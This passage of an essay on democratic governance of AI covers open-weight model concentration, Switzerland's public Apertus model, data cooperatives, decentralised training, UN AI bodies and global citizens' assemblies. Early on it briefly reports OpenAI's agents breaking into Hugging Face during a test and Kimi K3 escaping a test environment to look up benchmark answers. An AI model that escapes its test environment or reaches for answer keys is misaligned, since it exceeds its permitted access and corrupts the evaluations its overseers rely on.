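Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, had made a more careful version of the argument three years earlier, against proposals to license the developers of frontier models. He wrote that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer. Regulators who wanted a guarantee would have to deny the public the full model and offer only a restricted service. The few people with full access would have an enormous advantage, and others would try to gain access through theft, bribery or jobs at the right company. People would also compete for control of the licensing board, which Howard thought might become the most powerful group in the world without being elected.

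He preferred to regulate risky uses of AI, require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and protect that infrastructure directly. If everyone had powerful models, he expected the many people who wanted to prevent harm to outdo the few who wanted to cause it.

Later events have weakened one of Howard's premises, that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. Developers have to test a model to build it responsibly, and testing it means using it.

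It is still unclear whether his expectation about defenders is right. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, which favours attackers while updates are slow. In October, Nathan Lambert, who has long supported open models, asked whether he had misjudged the danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he wrote that a wave of serious vulnerabilities that month was when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on the people repairing the damage seemed to be a sign that the system was working.

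### Access is not a vote

Wide access to AI does not amount to democratic control of it, even if Zuckerberg and Howard are right about the danger of centralisation. Seger and colleagues distinguish democratising the use of AI from democratising its governance. Someone who downloads a model can change their copy, but had no say in whether the developer trained it, what it learned or whether it was safe to publish. The neighbours of someone who misuses it had no say either.

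A few companies still decide which models everyone else can modify. Technically's *What's going on with open weight models* cites figures up to March 2026 in which 70% of the models developers had built from existing ones were based on Alibaba's Qwen family. Far more companies publish open models than sell leading closed ones, but Interconnects AI calls adoption of the open models "brutally concentrated". Any of these companies can stop publishing weights. Meta did so before promising to resume, and nobody outside the company could have prevented the pause.

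Concentration is less dangerous among open-weight models than among closed ones, because Alibaba cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. If it stopped releasing models, those people could keep using and improving the ones they had. But they would fall further behind each month, and to catch up they would need another supplier with a few hundred million dollars.

Much of Zuckerberg's plan doesn't involve open weights. Meta would run the service on its own computers and auction processing power to paying users. He promised a fully private mode in which Meta could not see what people told their AI agents. That would be a considerable improvement on its present policy of training on nearly every conversation, but Meta could still change the terms.

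In the manifesto's most interesting concession, Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases met them. This would put a check on the chief executive's power to make an irreversible decision. Moonshot had no such check when it settled on 81%. As Axios describes them, however, the board's powers do not include stopping a release. A review that found a failure after Meta had published the weights would come too late to do much good. For the board to give the public any control, Meta would have to let it veto releases, publish its reasons and let someone other than Meta choose its members.

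### Delaying the release of weights

Before publishing a model's weights, developers can offer it as a hosted service, give defenders early access, or wait until closed models have advanced further. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October and published the weights on Hugging Face 12 days later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That was enough time to notice an embarrassing fault, but hardly enough for software companies around the world to prepare.

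Some evidence suggests that a longer head start helps. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 13 large American companies early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. A study summarised by Mediafax compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic had excluded. The 13 companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or about 36 more per company each month. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China, which resemble them more closely. Anthropic also picked the companies, so they may have been unusually good at using the model. The study also counted disclosed flaws rather than prevented attacks.

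Open models already lag closed ones by several months, though nobody planned this delay. Companies with access to the newest closed models can use that time to repair their systems before similar abilities become free to download. A hospital or a small country may gain little from the delay without access or help. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among Anthropic's 13 companies.

A common rule could improve on this without giving anyone permanent control over open models. Developers would submit a model to independent tests before publishing its weights. If it was much more dangerous than the open models already available, they would delay publication for a fixed period, and a public body would decide which hospitals, utilities and software projects in each participating country received it first. Once the weights were published, users could modify the model as they liked. If a model had a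 capability that no preparation could make safe, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to remove that capability or keep the weights private.

Open developers would lose customers because of the delay, and would lose them for nothing if a competitor published a similar model in the meantime. Moonshot and DeepSeek have little reason to wait for each other, or for Meta, unless the same rule binds all three.

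## Publicly and collectively built AI

Anyone who modifies an open-weight model depends on a company to publish the next one. Communities could escape that dependence by building their own models. They would then choose the training data, set the models' default behaviour and decide whether to release them. According to *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), the most advanced public model so far is Apertus, which Swiss public universities released in September 2025.

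### Who paid for Apertus and who controls it

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers published the weights, the training code and the means of rebuilding the training data, under a licence that allows commercial use.

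EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* dates the programme behind Apertus to December 2023, when it received more than 10 million GPU hours (one hour of work by one AI chip). The ETH Board, which supervises ETH Zurich and EPFL, later added 20 million Swiss francs for 2025–2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Industry partners and donors also contribute.

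Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the final training run of the larger model took about 6 million GPU hours on up to 4,096 chips. It used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two-thirds of the amount at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Sanders and Schneier estimate the cost of the computing at $36–100 million at commercial prices. The upper figure includes experiments.

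Public money paid for most of the project, but the public has little control over the result. The scientists wanted to make their own decisions and avoid obligations to politicians, so they kept the project largely independent of Swiss political institutions. This independence makes it harder for a government to change the model to suit its own purposes, but it also leaves voters with less oversight than they would expect over a public water or electricity company.

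### Whose text went into the model

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may copy. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect the text. The Apertus team checked again in January 2025 and removed text collected as far back as 2013 from sites that had since blocked AI crawlers. They lost about 8% of their English text and 4% of the rest.

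The rule still favours the developer, because the team treated a site's text as usable if it found no robots.txt file. The site's owner also makes the choice, so someone who posts on a forum can't withdraw their posts if the forum allows crawling. Sanders and Schneier add that the project does not seem ready to pay the people whose work it uses.

To protect individuals more directly, the team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. It also left about 2% of the text out of what the model had to predict, so that the model would not learn to recite whole passages. This largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

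The text used to train Apertus covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. Later training for conversation covers 149 languages, including Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026), a presentation by one of the project's leaders, makes the smaller claim that Apertus is conversational in "dozens of languages".

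### A charter that the researchers wrote

To decide how Apertus should answer controversial questions, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, on subjects such as preventing harm, personal autonomy and keeping humans in control. It then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88% of whom passed an attention check. On average, 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. Including neutral or unsure respondents in the total lowers the average to about 91%.

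These figures are high partly because the articles are hard to oppose; few people, for example, want a chatbot to ignore verified facts. The public institution's respondents could not propose articles or change the wording. Anthropic, a private company, gave the public more influence in this respect, since the Americans in its 2023 experiment contributed more than 1,000 statements of their own.

The researchers then used a method much like Anthropic's to train Apertus towards answers that scored highly against the charter. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did the scoring. A foreign company's model therefore interpreted the Swiss principles, although anyone can read the charter and the instructions given to the model.

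Hernández-Cano and colleagues promised to open the charter to wider participation. When the team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced the charter's new name, the Apertus Charter, but did not mention a public process for revising it.

### How Apertus compares with other models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the larger Apertus with other models that developers had trained to follow instructions:

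| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, in English (MMLU) | 69.6% | 77.9% | 87.5% | 86.6% |
| Knowledge, in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7% | 61.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Common sense, in many languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 51.5% |

OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open, while Llama and Qwen are open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba. Apertus did best on common sense in many languages but was well behind Llama and Qwen on knowledge. It even trailed them on the team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland. Before instruction training, the larger Apertus scored 60.2% on that test, compared with 72.7% for Qwen2.5 72B.

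The leading closed models were further ahead. GPT-5 scored above 92% on MMLU, while Sanders and Schneier found that Apertus was closer to the model behind the original 2022 ChatGPT. An engineer quoted in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* estimated that Apertus launched about two years behind the best American models.

Apertus 1.5 can interpret images, reason before answering and handle documents four times as long as before. Users disagree about how much this helps. Artificialy, a Swiss AI company, often prefers Apertus for translation but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, has not yet used it for clients, mainly because its answers stray too often from the sources it is given.

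In May 2026 Schlag expected Apertus 2.0 to be up to ten times larger than the current model and to be released later that year. The official roadmap now schedules it for 2027. Even at ten times the current size, it would have 700 billion parameters, a quarter of the 2.8 trillion in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Public AI and the Swiss cooperative

Most people don't have a computer that can run a 70-billion-parameter model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models therefore need public infrastructure and institutions to run and oversee them. Tan helps lead one attempt to provide this, the Public AI Inference Utility, a website where people can use Apertus and other public models.

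Public AI often likens its service to a public library or utility, but users don't govern it. Its *About us* page describes a non-profit project sponsored by Metagov, another non-profit, and mentions no members or voting rights. The project's funders are Mozilla, the Center for Cultural Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

Sanders and Schneier report that a separate cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, was founded to work with the Apertus team. In November 2025 an organiser expected about nine participants at first, and the group was still discussing whether to start an association, according to a transcript in *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025). Swiss cooperatives generally give each member one vote, as the Swiss SME Portal's *cooperative company* explains, so a large donor would have no more votes than a student. But because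 the cooperative is a partner of the Apertus team and not its owner, members could probably vote on access to the model but not on how the team trains it.

Public AI's other weakness is funding, because it has relied on computing power donated by CSCS, by public bodies in Australia, Germany and Singapore, and by companies including Amazon's cloud business. If the donors withdrew, the service would have to find paying users quickly. Public AI has said it will consider advertising, usage fees and premium subscriptions.

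### Ostrom's eight principles

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people overuse the resources they share. A herder who adds a cow to a common pasture gets all the benefit and bears only part of the damage, so every herder adds too many. Elinor Ostrom replied that this describes a pasture without rules. She studied irrigation systems, fisheries and alpine meadows that communities had managed for generations, some for centuries, and identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share.

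Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates these features for AI. Apertus has some of them:

| Principle | What it requires | Apertus | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A defined resource and a defined community | The files are well documented, but anyone may use them and users are not members | Partly |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Benefits in line with contributions | The languages and charter suit Switzerland, but users need not contribute | Partly |
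| Collective choice | Most people affected can help change the rules | Residents answered a survey, and the researchers set the rules | No |
| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to them | Anyone can inspect the model, but nobody can see what others do with their copies | Partly |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties that grow with the offence | Nobody can take back a downloaded copy | No |
| Conflict resolution | Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Users can report bad answers, but the team decides what to do about them | Partly |
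| Right to organise | The state respects the community's own rules | Public bodies pay and leave decisions to the scientists | Yes |
| Nested layers | Governance at several connected levels | Other groups adapt the model but have no formal say in the original | Partly |

The lack of sanctions matters less than it would on a pasture, because one person's download leaves just as much for everyone else, though it would matter more if the model were dangerous. The lack of collective choice is more serious. Garrido-Merchán considers collective choice the principle that most sharply separates a commons from a company, whose owners make the rules, and from a regulator, whose rules are set by statute. By that test, Apertus is a public research project that gives away its results, not yet a commons.

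Public computing time is limited, and a chip that is training Apertus can't do other work at the same time. Researchers apply for computing time in open calls, and the third call distributed 8.5 million GPU hours, according to EPFL. Apertus takes a significant share of the public supply, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges that people disagree about the allocation. Swiss citizens could reasonably be asked how much should go to a language model and how much to other uses, such as medical research.

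### Sharing control of data

Communities can also govern the data they contribute to AI. In a data trust, people pool their data under a trustee who has a legal duty to act in their interests. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and decide together who may use the data.

Individual privacy rights give people little bargaining power. One person who refuses to share medical records hardly affects a developer, but may lose access to a useful service. A cooperative of 100,000 patients could demand that a company train its model inside the hospital, publish the results and delete its copy of the records afterwards. With federated learning, the company would not need a copy, because each hospital would train the model on its own records and send back only the changes to the model.

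*AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) describes how Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit in New Zealand, built a model to help revive the Māori language. In ten days, 2,500 people gave the organisation 310 hours of recordings. It trained the model on its own equipment and wrote a licence to stop others using the data against the community.

Te Hiku had bargaining power because few other recordings of the language existed. A cooperative of people who write in English would have much less, since a developer could find similar text elsewhere. Data cooperatives remain rare, which Hypha's *The Other AI* attributes to a lack of starting capital, the difficulty of complying with privacy law, technical problems and the convenience of free services that collect data in return.

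### Training on many owners' machines

A community without a supercomputer could try to combine the computers its members already have. Large training runs normally use thousands of chips joined by very fast connections. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the text. The copies gradually diverge, so the chips keep combining their changes into a single updated model.

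Newer methods let each copy of the model train alone for much longer before the copies are combined. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that these methods often cut communication by a factor of 500. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit internet connection. Machines that sent it after every five seconds of training would spend 97% of their time waiting. INTELLECT-1, which contributors trained over the internet, combined its copies only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the same transfer would take about 7% of the time.

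By mid-2025 the startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had used chips on different continents to train models of about 10 billion parameters, a seventh of the size of the larger Apertus model. The models did worse on tests than ordinary models of similar size, though the startups mainly wanted to prove that the method worked.

If decentralised training improves, people could build capable models without asking a large company or a government, but a government would also find it harder to stop someone training a dangerous one. A conventional training run needs a large building and a great deal of electricity, and somebody is in charge of it. A fully decentralised run would have nobody in charge and would continue if some of the machines dropped out. Nobody had achieved this by mid-2025, but some projects were aiming for it.

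The same methods could help a company evade rules based on training compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but if the company split it equally among ten cloud providers, each would see only a fifth of the threshold amount. The providers would have to share information to notice that the whole run exceeded the threshold.

Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can also adopt decentralised training methods and have far more chips. Decentralised training is therefore a weak way to counter their dominance for now. Their lead also limits the danger from decentralised training, but only for capabilities that need a model close to the frontier.

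### Votes that people can buy

Decentralised training borrows much of its design from blockchains, and many blockchain projects let people vote with digital tokens that they can buy and sell. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) examines these projects, known as decentralised autonomous organisations. Each token usually carries one vote, so someone with 1,000 tokens has 1,000 times as many votes as someone with one.

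Low turnout makes this worse. Imagine an AI project in which five investors hold 300,000 tokens between them and 10,000 volunteers hold 70 each. The volunteers have 70% of the votes, but if only a fifth of them vote, they cast 140,000 votes and the investors can outvote them. The volunteers would need a turnout of about 43% to match the investors. In a cooperative with one vote per member, the investors would have five of the 10,005 votes.

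Balietti and colleagues identify concentrated token ownership and low participation as problems in existing organisations that vote with tokens, where a few holders could end up in control. Their evidence comes from areas such as finance, science and gaming, so AI projects might do better. To do so, they would have to change the voting rule or limit how many tokens anyone can hold, because spreading a model across thousands of computers does not spread the votes.

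### Whether the public can afford the frontier

The main objection to public AI is that the most capable models cost too much. Apertus provides a basis for a rough estimate of that cost. California's law on frontier developers applies to those who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 15 times the computation in Apertus's final training run. At the same efficiency and the prices Sanders and Schneier assume, a run of that size would cost about $530–890 million, before salaries and failed experiments.

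No existing AI cooperative could come close to paying that, but a group of countries could. Split equally among the EU's 27 members, the cost would be about $20–33 million each, less than the computing for Switzerland's Apertus model would have cost at commercial rates. This money would pay for only one training run, though. To stay near the frontier, the countries would have to keep training new models and agree each time on who pays and who decides.

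Equipment is a tighter limit for a single small country. The Apertus team estimates it could repeat its training run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. Ten times as much computation would occupy all 10,752 chips of its supercomputer for about 11 months, leaving none for other scientists. Apertus 2.0 may need less computation than that. Schlag expects it to cost no more to run than the first version, which suggests it would use only some of its parameters for each word.

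Singapore's experience supports the objection. Its public SEA-LION project trained its first models from scratch, but later versions mostly adapted models from Google and Alibaba. The project has since used Apertus for one version, partly because SEA-LION's developers can see exactly what data Apertus was trained on. Countries that share a base model don't each have to pay for their own. In the Taipei Times, Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan advise middle-sized powers to cooperate first on problems where good data already exist and each participant gains more than it gives up.

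### Public models that are good enough

Schlag said in the CSCS (2026) announcement that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models". Many tasks don't need a frontier model. The canton of Ticino uses a version of the smaller Apertus to translate government documents, including its migration office's files on individual people. The canton can therefore keep the documents on its own systems. Artificialy adapted the model, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*.

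Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, run Apertus on their own equipment to search years of cantonal parliament debates for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Kostakis and Tympas argue that small, specialised models can match larger ones. That is plausible for translation or a single language, but Liip's experience suggests that it is not yet true for answering city residents' questions accurately.

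Apertus has been downloaded four million times, but many people download a model and never use it. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 modified versions. Those figures are small compared with a commercial chatbot's audience, but each deployment gives an organisation an alternative if a company raises its prices or changes its terms.

A public model gives its users control over their own tools, but much less over anyone else's. Ticino can decide how AI translates its migration files, but not whether a company on another continent trains a model that could break into the computers storing those files.

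## The United Nations process and global citizens' assemblies

A country that wants a say in the AI that companies in other countries train needs an international agreement. Nearly every government has a seat at the United Nations, which now has a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference on governing it, but neither can make rules. Campaigners want the public to take part in this process, and two more ambitious proposals would have citizens from around the world write the rules themselves.

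### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years. AP (2026) reports that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and that the General Assembly approved the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel.

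Members serve in a personal capacity, and UNRIC's *AI explained* describes the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Choosing them was still political, and Ukraine abstained in the vote because one member is a Russian expert on AI regulation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, says that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists lose credibility if politicians influence them.

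The Panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and will publish a comprehensive report in 2027. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the Panel's warning that governments need evidence to act well, but may be too late if they wait until it is clear. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) highlights the Panel's finding that there are more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary and concentrated in companies.

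Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July. Over 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, and every member state may take part. Companies, universities and civil society groups can also register, and individuals can send written comments. The participant categories do not include members of the public chosen by lot.

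The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allotted governments two hours of the opening plenary and other groups one hour. Five coalitions of civil society organisations later reported that they had few opportunities to engage directly with governments, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance*.

The two groups may also want different things. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that, in the written comments, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. The commenters were self-selected, so this shows little about the wider public, but it is still a reason not to assume that governments will raise other people's concerns.

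The Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs and is not a negotiating forum. For the second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, the co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold consultations in which governments agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that these will feed into a UN review in September 2027. Governments would then have agreed on what to discuss, but not yet on any rules.

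### American opposition and Chinese support

The resolution that created the Dialogue passed by consensus, so the United States did not block it. At a Security Council debate a month later, only the United States opposed the UN's role, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the Panel's members. An American diplomat told the General Assembly that her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Later that month, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and warned against "centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

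Fear of concentrated power is also the third step in the argument for shared rules. It is a weak criticism of these two bodies, because the panel writes reports and the conference cannot negotiate, so neither controls anything. It would be a stronger criticism of a UN agency with enforcement powers.

China voted for the Panel, and its ambassador spoke at the Dialogue about reducing inequalities in AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a huge Chinese delegation at AI for Good, a UN technology summit at the same venue that week. Trump administration officials and the heads of the leading American laboratories stayed away. China gives up little by supporting the UN process while that process cannot restrict Chinese companies. China is also building its own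 group of 29 countries, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica.

Chatham House accepts that the UN process cannot bind either power and sees more promise in technical work among other countries. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that countries can exchange. This would be much less than a set of common minimum standards, but such standards would depend on it. California decided that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not require a report. A global reporting rule would achieve little if every country could define "incident" that narrowly.

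Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, hopes for something closer to aviation, where governments created a UN agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI and co-led the Dialogue's session on safety. The comparison omits a large difference in incentives. An airline needs permission to land in another country, so every government had a reason to join and could exclude planes that broke the rules. A developer needs no such permission to publish a model's weights.

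### The campaign for a Citizens' Track

Connected by Data, a group that wants communities to have a say over data and AI, is the interim secretariat of a campaign for a Citizens' Track, which would add public deliberation to the UN's meetings of governments and experts. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) set out the campaign's requests before the Geneva meeting. The Panel would look into gaps in the evidence on public attitudes. The Dialogue would identify questions that needed wider debate, and citizens' assemblies around the world would answer these in time for the 2027 meeting. Affected communities would also help check whether governments and companies had kept their commitments.

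The submission's position is close to the argument for shared rules and local freedom. It cites subsidiarity and calls for a global "governance floor" that covers only what requires action at world level and leaves regional or thematic groups free to go further.

In a white paper published on the Dialogue's opening day, the campaigners ask leaders to create "docking points", fixed places in an official process where evidence from public deliberation must be considered. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, says this would align AI with a wider range of public interests, give communities more influence and strengthen accountability. Funders would pay for local assemblies and for the institutions that link them to world meetings. The campaigners also compiled more than 80 cases of public participation in AI, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of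 AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

One British case shows how public discussion can influence policy when it is linked to a body that can act on the results. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned a project in which teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions on generative AI. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, and many stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies reports that the results led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. Connected by Data worked on the project, so it is not a neutral judge, but the explanation is plausible because the department had asked the question and had the power to act on the answer.

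On 31 July the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, which Citizens' Track on AI describes as practical steps to support a citizens' track. The UN has given no public sign of adopting them. Citizens' Track on AI lists four areas of agreement from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting. The closest to a citizens' track is a call for "multistakeholder engagement", which organisations can satisfy without involving ordinary citizens.

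The campaign wants hundreds of community assemblies to contribute to the next Dialogue. At the end of July, Connected by Data (2026) had no dedicated budget for this and was still working out who would run it, though it held workshops in September to design a toolkit for the assemblies. Even if the UN accepted every request, the assemblies would advise a conference that cannot make rules.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

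Organisers have already shown that they can choose a citizens' assembly from the whole world. In 2021 the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis brought together 100 people online. The organisers randomly selected 100 points on a map, weighted by population density, and local organisations near each point recruited several candidates. A second lottery picked 100 people from the combined pool to roughly match the world's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education.

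The members sent a declaration to COP26, that year's UN climate summit in Glasgow. The negotiators did not have to act on it or reply. Its clearest effect has been on later assemblies. In a foreword to the *Global Assembly Evaluation Report*, the political theorist John Dryzek hoped the lessons would inform efforts towards "a more participatory and democratic global order".

A permanent successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Its first topic, like its predecessor's, was climate. For the COP30 summit in Brazil, the organisers chose another 100 people by lot, who spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. According to the notice for the Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead*, Brazil promised to invite the assembly to report back at the following summit, a commitment the 2021 members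 did not have. Patel and Wilson (2025), who are both closely involved in the assembly, wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that they expected it to start discussing AI in early 2026.

In May 2026 Davies still described a world assembly on AI as a proposal, and thought a clear commitment from the Dialogue would help raise money for it. Another group, the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, plans deliberative polls on AI in more than 100 countries.

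### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore, who criticised Anthropic for writing Claude's constitution without involving its users, proposed a world consultation in August 2026. She was responding to a statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI but gave the public no role. She would prefer to start with in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, but because there may not be time, she proposes three tiers that run at different speeds.

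In the first, AI companies would use their models to ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, more people than any government reaches. Within months, the models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution for AI.

In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online in real time, with AI facilitators. Participants could correct the models' reasoning and replace recommendations. In the third, every country and region would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a final global assembly convened by the UN. That assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

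The constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She thinks countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips.

### One Project's Global AI Assembly

One Project, an organisation that promotes economic democracy, wants the public to have much more than moral influence. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* makes four demands:

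- **Rules.** Citizens' assemblies would decide which risks are unacceptable and what safeguards and transparency companies owe the public. Experts would turn those decisions into technical standards.
- **Goals.** Governments would pay for AI that serves public needs. Companies that train on humanity's collective knowledge would have to devote a significant share of their resources to public priorities.
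- **Wealth.** A public dividend would take a share of the productivity gains from AI, in other industries as well as at AI companies. The public would decide how to spend it through participatory budgeting, in which residents choose between projects.
- **Ownership.** The public would hold a governing share in AI companies above a certain size, through institutions independent of the government of the day.

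One Project proposes a new international body, the Global AI Assembly (GAIA), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Local assemblies would decide matters such as whether to allow a data centre, how a city uses AI in public services and how to spend local revenue from AI. Safety and environmental standards would stay global so that places could not compete by lowering them.

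| | Landemore's proposal | One Project's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | A world constitution for AI | Binding rules, public goals, a dividend and company shares |
| First participants | Users of AI platforms | People drawn by lot |
| Convener | AI companies, then the UN | A new international body |
| Force | Reputation and possible exclusion from benefits | Laws, control of chips, taxes, lawsuits and votes as a shareholder |
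| Local role | Assemblies that feed into the final text | Assemblies that decide local matters and feed into global ones |

Buying a governing share would be expensive. At the market price, 30% of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $300 billion. One Project thinks the most likely opportunity is a crisis in which a company needs a bailout and the public can demand shares in return. It also mentions golden shares, which typically let the holder veto specified decisions. These would be much cheaper, but a veto can only block a company's decisions, and One Project wants the public to set the company's direction.

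The proposal also overstates what assemblies have achieved. It calls the recommendations of France's citizens' convention on climate "binding", but the French government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. Ireland's assemblies did lead to constitutional change on marriage and abortion, because parliament put the questions to a referendum and voters approved them. There is no world parliament that could do the same for GAIA.

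### Who a world sample leaves out

In an assembly of 100, each member represents about 82 million people. A simple lottery would give India about 18 seats, China 17 and the United States four. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would have about a one-in-four chance of getting a seat. A group making up 1% of humanity, such as a religious minority, would have a 37% chance of getting none.

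An assembly of 1,000 people would almost certainly include someone from such a group, but the organisers would need far more interpreters and facilitators. They could also reserve seats for people particularly affected by AI. Davies names indigenous communities and the workers who label data for AI companies among the groups missing from current discussions. However, reserving seats makes the assembly less representative of the world's population, and someone has to decide who should get them.

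The UN uses a different idea of equality, in which each state counts the same. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with fewer than 50,000 people, will co-chair the next Dialogue, but it would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of a seat in a 100-member assembly chosen by global lottery. A small country might reasonably trust the UN more than an assembly that was fairer to individuals.

Landemore's first tier would reach far more people but would be less representative. In 1936 an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, received more than two million replies to its election poll and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. The replies came disproportionately from people who opposed him, and collecting more replies in the same way would not have corrected this. A consultation through chatbots would similarly miss people who are offline or avoid AI. A well-drawn sample of 10,000 people would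 measure opinion better than 100 million volunteers.

Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. But she argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. That correction took generations, however, and women had to fight for it. Her later tiers would have to correct the draft much sooner, before companies trained their models on it.

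### When regions disagree

Landemore wants the consultation to publish results by region so that one global average does not hide disagreements. She expects people in the West to put more weight on individual privacy, and people in Africa and India to care more about development and national control of data.

A global assembly that publishes its disagreements still needs a rule for settling them. Suppose a proposal has 80% support in regions that hold 85% of the world's population, and 20% support in the one remaining region. Worldwide support is 71%, so the proposal passes if the assembly counts everyone together but fails if it needs a majority in every region. Requiring a majority in every region protects the dissenting region but also gives it a veto.

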